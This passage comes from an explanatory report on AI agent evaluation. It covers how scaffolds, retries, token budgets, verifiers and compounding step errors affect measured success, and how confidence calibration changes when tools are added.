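The planning scaffolds also used fewer tool calls. On Level 2, agents averaged 22 calls per attempt in ReAct, 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. After a tool error, they still reached the right answer 38%, 57% and 51% of the time, respectively. All of these results come from models with hidden reasoning switched off. Starace had planned to leave it on but found in pilot runs that its cost was unpredictable. A model that reasons before acting may do some of the planning itself, so the gaps between scaffolds could differ with reasoning on.

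Earlier work also found an effect this large. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. But the scaffold sometimes makes almost no difference. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with the company's own scaffold and 67.3% with another, mini-SWE-agent.

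### Should every model use the same scaffold?

If two models run in different scaffolds, their scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the models. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore propose comparing models in one standard scaffold. They compare it to a wind tunnel, which shows how two wings differ under the same conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. Benchmarks would keep their own tasks and tools, while the standard would fix how the software builds prompts, stores memory and reads tool calls. The standard would have numbered versions, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions.

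Small choices in a scaffold's design can decide whether a run succeeds. If a model puts an extra comma in a tool call, a strict scaffold rejects the call, while a lenient one repairs it. When a task outgrows the context window, one scaffold might delete the oldest messages, while another stores them for later retrieval. A model may fail in the first and succeed in the second only because the first deleted an early search result that the model needed.

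The main objection is that people always use a model with some scaffold, so evaluators should test the combination. Zhu and colleagues agree that this is the right way to evaluate a product. But they object to using a commercial agent such as Claude Code to compare models from different companies, because the agent's developer has tuned it for the developer's own models. They also accept that a controlled environment is less realistic, and compare it to a written exam, which complements watching someone at work.

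This answer works only if the standard scaffold doesn't favour some models, and the evidence suggests that it can. In the UniACE tests, Zhu and colleagues compared scores in their shared scaffold with those published for the original benchmarks. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 27 points on a database benchmark, apparently because the shared scaffold had a more reliable format for tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 36 points on simulated retail customer service. On an earlier version of that retail test, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The scaffold seems to have suited GPT-3.5-Turbo better, since GPT-4o's longer replies appear from the logs to have delayed its tool calls or broken the expected format.

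Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern on a web navigation benchmark, where Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A general-purpose scaffold also tends to understate what models can do. On two benchmarks, one for reproducing research and one for repairing software, scaffolds built for the task beat a general one in 20 of 24 comparisons. However, reversals as large as GPT-4o's may be unusual. Starace cites Ndzomga's (2026) study of 33 scaffolds, in which scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the systems' ranking stayed stable.

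GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players have to work out without instructions, show how much a model's score can depend on memory alone. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The best score was 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. This scaffold also cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

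OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the lower score, but its headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's memory features are not specific to the games, and the model still had to work out the rules. The 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do with those features, but Claude Opus 5 was tested under other conditions, so the 70-point gap is a poor measure of the difference between the models.

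ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels, which is better than choosing one. The standard scaffold allows comparison between companies, and the provider's own scaffold shows what a customer can expect from using it with the model. A one-turn test is even more standardised. It has no tool calls to misread and no long history to store, so it needs much less software that could favour one model over another.

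## What do retries and larger budgets add?

A model may solve a task on its second or third attempt after failing on its first, even if its tools and scaffold stay the same. A larger budget can also help by letting a single run continue longer. How much a user gains depends on why the earlier attempts failed and whether there is a way to recognise a right answer.

### Measuring repeated attempts

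Pass@k suits a search for a working program or proof, where one success in k attempts is enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right every time.

Suppose an evaluator runs each task n times and counts c successes. The standard estimates are

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

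pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, there are 28 possible pairs of attempts. One pair contains two failures and 15 pairs contain two successes, so the task contributes 27/28 (96%) to pass@2 and 15/28 (54%) to pass^2.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows that putting the observed success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, limits the use of pass^k as a forecast to new attempts that are independent of each other, on the same task and with the same configuration. Attempts are not independent if the agent carries notes from a failed attempt into the next one.

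### Failures cluster on the same tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting messages and saved web pages. Nearly every model ran in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each combination, for 53,100 runs in total. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score. It succeeded on 62.5% of single attempts. Over three attempts, it succeeded at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time.

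If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the results would be very different:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7%

pass^3 = 0.625³ = 24.4%

The three measured rates also determine how often Astra succeeded exactly once or exactly twice.

| Successes in three attempts | Measured (%) | If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 26.4 |
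| 2 | 14.8 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 24.4 |

Astra either always succeeded or always failed on about 74% of tasks, compared with the 30% expected if outcomes were independent across attempts. The measured rates imply that another attempt at the same task succeeds only about 23% of the time after one failure, but about 86% of the time after one success. The attempts are separate runs, so a failure doesn't make the next attempt worse, but it is evidence that the task is hard for Astra.

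If p is the probability of success on a task, pass@3 is the average of 1 − (1 − p)³ over tasks and pass^3 is the average of p³. For a given average p, more variation between tasks lowers pass@3 and raises pass^3. If Astra always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, both would be 62.5%.

A one-turn confidence score can mislead someone who uses it to plan several attempts. A model that stated 62.5% confidence on every task would be calibrated for Astra's single attempts. But a user who treated each attempt as an independent 62.5% chance would expect a 94.7% chance of at least one success in three attempts, which is almost 20 points too high.

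Differences between the five scaffolds combined in Astra's results don't explain the clustering. In the Codex scaffold alone, Astra succeeded on 64.7% of single attempts. It succeeded on all three attempts 54.7% of the time, about twice the 27.1% expected if attempts were independent.

Some repeated failures reflect strict grading more than an inability to do the task. A run had to meet every criterion to pass. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs across all models chose the right venue, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. A model that habitually leaves out such details will probably do so again on a retry. The grading was also inconsistent. When the language model that graded most of the tasks graded 40 submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of Astra's mixed results may therefore be grading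 noise, in which case its real successes and failures cluster even more than the recorded ones.

Older results also show that success over repeated attempts depends on how success rates vary between tasks. In simulated retail customer service, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts about 25% of the time. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would succeed on all eight only 2% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, at 128 mathematics problems. The model's average success rate was 27%, which would give a 96% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Using the measured rate for each problem lowers that to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

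Because models differ in how consistent they are, retries can change their ranking. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 software security repairs, GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Their single-attempt scores were within three points, but Opus solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts (pass@4), compared with 72.8% for Astra. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also slightly overtook Astra on pass@4, although its single-attempt score was 6.6 points lower.

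Switching to another model helps only if the models fail on different tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of coding requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed the same 44 chains, whereas 0.2 such chains would be expected if the models failed independently. After eight attempts by every model, 19 chains remained unsolved. Switching looks more useful on *CWE-bench*, where Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once in four attempts, and Opus, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226. Part of that increase comes from having twelve attempts instead of four.

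### Picking out the right attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a user with ten different answers still has to choose one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. Their model Codex-S, an early code generator, solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Selection by the model's own confidence therefore added about 7 points, compared with about 40 for perfect selection.

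Iyengar gives a formula for how an imperfect checker limits the benefit of retries. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, r the probability that the checker accepts a right attempt, and w the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that it accepts any given attempt is then

s = rp + w(1 − p)

If the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, its probability of success after N attempts is

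(rp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The fraction rp/s is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and the bracket is the probability that the checker accepts at least one attempt. Suppose p is 30%, and the checker accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. After ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right, but only a 78% chance that the system submits a right one. More attempts cannot raise the success rate above 79%, the value of rp/s.

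Adding more checkers may not solve this problem, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, has a similar weakness. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its accuracy stayed near 43% on a set of mathematics problems, even though at least one attempt was right on 98% of them.

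A model that checks an agent's work can do better by gathering evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested a model's choices among an agent's attempts on 36 tasks where the choice mattered. The model picked a right attempt on 24 tasks when it scored the record of each attempt, and on 30 when it ran specific checks on the results. Most of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided the choice. The model still made mistakes when it ran checks, including two cases where it approved a failed attempt after checking it against what the agent itself had left behind. In *VeriHarness* (2026), majority voting and judging brought modest gains on long office tasks, while a structured procedure for checking claims against the files brought larger ones. Giving the checker the files without this procedure produced about half the procedure's gain.

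A checker can be a small model. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters trained to find failures in agents' work. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. Scout's advantage was only about 2 points on software repairs, perhaps because most of its training data came from command-line work.

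Poor selection can also spoil a single long run. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, point out that an agent may have a correct proof in its memory and still submit a flawed revision. Its final score would be the same if it had never found a proof, but in that case it would need better ideas or more time rather than better judgement about its own work.

### Retries with and without feedback

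An agent's success is self-judged if the agent has to decide whether its answer is right and when to stop. It is externally confirmed if the agent learns from an outside check, such as a grader or test suite, that its answer is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this confirmation makes. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

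The study covers twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026. It tests Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, and it uses earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Tools | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert knowledge | 100 | No | 5 million |
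| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | No | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | Yes | 10 million |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | Yes | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Yes | 30 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | Yes | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network | 1 | Yes | 100 million |

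On the five main benchmarks, each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions, with hidden reasoning on. In one condition, the software replied to each submission only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, or its score on HealthBench, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. The model could submit up to 999 times per run, but the run ended early if it kept giving the same answer. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary. The cybersecurity runs followed a similar procedure, with confirmation of success.

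The table below gives the average gains in percentage points. The budget column compares the typical published budget with the study's cap, combining both feedback conditions. The resubmission columns compare a model's first submission with everything it submitted during the run. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that share the same total budget, and counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

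| Benchmark | Larger budget | Resubmission without feedback | Resubmission with feedback | Ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |

The gains from resubmission and from larger budgets overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. A benchmark can show a large gain from resubmission and almost none from a larger budget, because the useful resubmissions fit within the usual budget. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations already allow up to about 16 million tokens per run, while HLE evaluations typically allow about 64,000. For the cybersecurity benchmarks, the study reports curves instead of comparable gains. Performance was still rising at the cap for all ten models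 on the hacking challenges and for three of the five on the network attack.

The models had no tools on HLE and HealthBench, so search and code execution can't explain the gains there. On HLE, the reported gains imply that models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission. Further submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by trying each option. Some short answers may still be easy to guess in a dozen attempts, but feedback also prompts a model to abandon an answer it would otherwise have kept. Without feedback, 98% of HLE runs ended because the model was repeating itself.

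Grading errors are unlikely to explain the HLE gain, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 answers that two stronger models agreed were wrong. The HealthBench gains are less certain because its grader was much noisier. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise averages out, since the grader's errors were about as often too high as too low. But the study uses the highest-scoring submission in each run, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Part of the HealthBench gain may therefore come from having more submissions that the grader could score too high.

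Even the results without feedback overstate what a model achieves by its own judgement, because the study counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

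Many users can't tell an agent whether its answer is correct. Someone who asks an HLE-style question usually doesn't know the answer, and a doctor may not learn for weeks whether advice was right. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. Even then, a program can pass all its developers' tests and still contain a fault. The gain measured with feedback therefore assumes a reliable checker, and users without one should expect a smaller gain.

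### Why newer models often gain more from large budgets

On most benchmarks, newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and about 0 if release date makes no difference. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking challenges, 0.87 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on HLE, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench. Each correlation is based on only six models, or ten for the hacking challenges.

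A model may reach a higher final score because it started higher, without gaining more from the extra tokens. Newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

The higher scores seem to come mainly from newer models' ability to solve harder tasks, some of which need long runs. If a model lacks a necessary skill, extra tokens mostly produce repeated failures. Once a model has that skill, a larger budget gives it time to explore, test its work and recover from mistakes. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. Greater efficiency mattered less, since newer models used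 clearly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks.

But newer models generally gain less from starting again. The benefit of ten short runs over one long run declined with release date on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, because each short run had only a tenth of the budget. Resubmitting also tended to help newer models less on HLE and TerminalBench, where they solved more tasks on the first submission.

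More computation helps less when a task is short or the model already has enough of it. Koc and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting added 19.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 2.9 to 4.2 points for the three leading models, while Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell by 4.1 points.

A small fixed budget can therefore hide some of the progress between model generations, particularly on long tasks. Published reports often leave out the details needed to judge how much is hidden. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for their seven benchmarks, 42 didn't state a token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions a model could make.

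## Can step-by-step accuracy be multiplied into success on a long task?

One-turn tests measure single answers, but an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to multiply. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then

P(success) = p^n

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives H, the length of task that the model completes with probability s:

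H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a one-turn test, but by the formula it can complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Such a small gain is also hard to measure. On 1,000 questions, it means one error instead of ten, and a handful of wrong reference answers would hide the difference.

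In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes a time-based version of the formula. If an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute that a task would take a human, doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would then complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. Ord offers this as a baseline for measuring real agents, which deviate from it in several ways.

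### A long task with nothing to plan

An agent can fail at a long task because it chooses a bad plan, lacks a fact or makes a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that isolates slips by supplying the knowledge and the plan in the prompt. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with hidden reasoning off.

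All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models generally lasted longer than smaller ones, though their first-turn scores barely differed.

The first turn is also easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookups and additions separately, the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns. Accuracy fell when a model had to keep a running total while looking up new numbers, so testing either skill alone would not reveal the problem.

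Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers judged each turn against the total the model had given on the previous one, so an old mistake carried forward did not count as a new one. To find out why accuracy fell, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the history filled with errors. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue text the way it began, and after many mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

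Hidden reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate on turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because of the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, making the model more likely to treat each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their steps did not have the same benefit. Asking models to recheck earlier totals did not reliably help either, because the rechecks filled up the context window and sometimes contained mistakes.

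Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six of the dictionary's numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. GPT-5 would most likely make no errors on a test of 1,000 single steps, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a model with several times its error rate.

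Later work supports the view that keeping track of intermediate results matters. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had models write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the models' tracking of the counter much more than their processing of the current item. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call without an error.

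At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. Through one provider, 34 runs returned an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were right. Another 71 returned no answer. Counting them all as failures would reduce the success rate to 20%, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted. Success collapsed when the scaffold removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, whereas the Qwen3 models had managed their simpler task without their earlier reasoning. The benefit of reasoning on a long task can therefore depend on whether the scaffold keeps it in the context between turns.

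### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs ended so early, because those runs contained no earlier errors. It lowers the success rate only on tasks that tolerate some mistakes, since a task that one mistake ruins has already failed before self-conditioning can begin. Suppose an agent enters three figures with 90% accuracy, and the result is usable if at least two are right. If the errors are independent, the result is usable 97% of the time. If a mistake reduces the agent's accuracy on the remaining figures to 50%, the result is usable only 88% of the time.

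There are signs of this in realistic work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite results for a software agent built on GPT-4. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Failed edits are probably more common on difficult files, which may account for some of that gap. The experiments with rewritten histories avoid this problem because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

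However, an agent can get past many errors through its own later reasoning and actions, which is called error recovery. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a task that asks for two new files in a directory that doesn't exist. An agent that first tries to create the files gets an error message, but it can then create the directory, try again and complete the task. Under the compounding formula, this run would count as a failure from its first step.

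In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from errors. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Two language models found candidate errors, and three researchers checked them. Agents recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, the recovery rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

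Agents can complete a task despite making errors. They did so in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 21% of the runs where they recovered from none, and 18% of the runs where they recovered from only some. Recovery probably doesn't cause the whole difference between 60% and 21%, because easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery can matter. At each step, a run that is on track has a 3% chance of going wrong. A run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. With no recovery, about 5% of runs are on track after 100 steps, which matches the compounding formula. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about 60% are on track. Accuracy while nothing has gone wrong is the same in both cases, and that is all a one-turn test could measure.

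To repair a mistake, agents need evidence of it and have to act on that evidence. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures overstate how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because runs that agents successfully repaired were less likely to be in a sample of failures. But they show that the agents could have avoided many of the failures with information they already had.

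Smaller models seem to recover less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps in conversations that required tools. How an agent chooses its actions may matter too. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong move, while agents that compared possible futures before acting often did. Some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone.

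*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiplication directly. Nineteen models attempted small jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, both alone and in chains of up to 20 jobs. For chains of two, multiplying the success rates on the separate jobs predicted 84.3% success, and the models achieved 84.4%. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%. These figures exclude two groups that contained many chains that no model had passed. Including them lowers the observed rate for chains of 20 to 61%.

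Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last job in a chain and the earlier jobs that later work depended on. The median successful run on a 20-job chain made 14 tool calls, so the chain was not 20 separate tests. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early jobs in a simulated world tends to handle the later ones there too. In 77% of failed runs, the agent did the work correctly but gave an unacceptable final answer, and nearly all of those runs came from two of the nine worlds. A formula that assumes the same risk at every step cannot account for such differences.

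### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

Differences between tasks can also make a forecast wrong even when the agent's confidence is calibrated at each step. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have steps that always succeed, and the other half have steps that succeed 80% of the time. Every task has ten steps, and all ten have to succeed. The agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart in advance, so it states 90% confidence at every step. Over the first steps of all tasks it is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of them succeed. Multiplying its confidence over ten steps gives 0.9^10, or 35%. The true success rate is

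½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8^10 = 55%

The agent has not learned from how the task is going. After nine successes in a row, the task has an 88% chance of being one of the easy ones, so 90% is too low for the tenth step. The table shows what the agent should say if every earlier step has succeeded.

| Step | Correct confidence in this step | True chance that all steps so far succeed | Product if the agent always says 90% |
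|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 55.4% | 34.9% |

Multiplying the correct confidence for all ten steps gives 55%, as it should. This follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(all n steps succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 succeeded) × … × P(step n succeeds | all earlier steps succeeded)

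The rule holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, but the product is valid only if each confidence is right given the history so far. Ordinary calibration requires less, only that confidence be right on average over all the steps that receive the same number. An agent that could recognise the kind of task at the outset would do better still. It would assign 100% to each step of an easy task and 80% to each step of a hard one. The products, 100% and 11%, would both be correct, and the user could see from them which tasks are likely to fail.

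The product can also be too high. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is zero. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

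P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the example with easy and hard tasks, the correlation between any two steps is only 0.11. This correlation raises the chance that both steps succeed from 81% to 82%, but over ten steps, multiplying the step accuracies understates the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can also make agents appear to become more reliable as they work. In the example, the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed falls from 10% at the first step to 2.4% at the tenth. The rate falls because most of the hard tasks have already dropped out, not because any task has become easier.

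This affects how to interpret data from METR, which measures how AI success rates vary with the time a task takes humans. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising risk can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation in success comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of declining risk for any model. For five leading models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested rising risk. That conclusion depends on several assumptions the data can't test, and difficulty that grows faster than human working time would produce the same pattern.

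Even a valid product gives only the probability that every step succeeds. An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete a task after several failed steps, so its chance of success may be much higher. Hathidara avoids this problem by asking at each step for the probability that the whole run will succeed, which allows for later repairs. Confidence from a one-turn test supplies at most the first factor in the product, because the model has no earlier steps to consider.

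## Does confidence stay calibrated when a model is given tools?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without tools. It states 80% confidence on 500 of them and gets 400 right, and states 20% on the other 500 and gets 100 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The model then gets a search engine, which raises its accuracy to 90% on the first group and 70% on the second. The table shows the results if its stated confidence stays the same and if it changes to match the new accuracy.

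| | No tools | With search, confidence unchanged | With search, confidence updated to 90% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

If the model's confidence doesn't change, it is 10 points too low on half the questions and 50 points too low on the other half, which gives an ECE of 0.30. The Brier score gets much worse even though the answers are much better. The AUROC falls because search helps most on the questions where the model was least accurate without it, which brings the two groups closer together in accuracy. Updating the confidence doesn't restore the AUROC, since the first group still ranks above the second.

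The model's estimates of what it can recall are as good as they were without tools, but it now has to predict whether its answer will be right after a search.

In this example, the model with search is underconfident by 30 points. In experiments, real models are more often overconfident, because their confidence does rise when they use tools, sometimes on wrong answers.

### Confidence in wrong answers

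*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of search and code execution on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model answered each question directly, as an agent with a prompt describing the tools, and as an agent after reinforcement learning on tool use. The search tests were HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The code tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems.

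To measure overconfidence, the researchers averaged the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Each cell below lists results for direct answers, prompted tool use and trained tool use, in that order. The last column is this average confidence minus accuracy, a rough estimate of overall overconfidence.

| Test | Tool | Accuracy (%) | Confidence on wrong answers | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
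|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5, 34.3, 43.1 | 0.879, 0.901, 0.948 | 72, 56, 52 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7, 22.4, 27.4 | 0.859, 0.911, 0.967 | 67, 69, 69 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2, 4.4, 18.2 | 0.968, 0.915, 0.868 | 85, 87, 69 |
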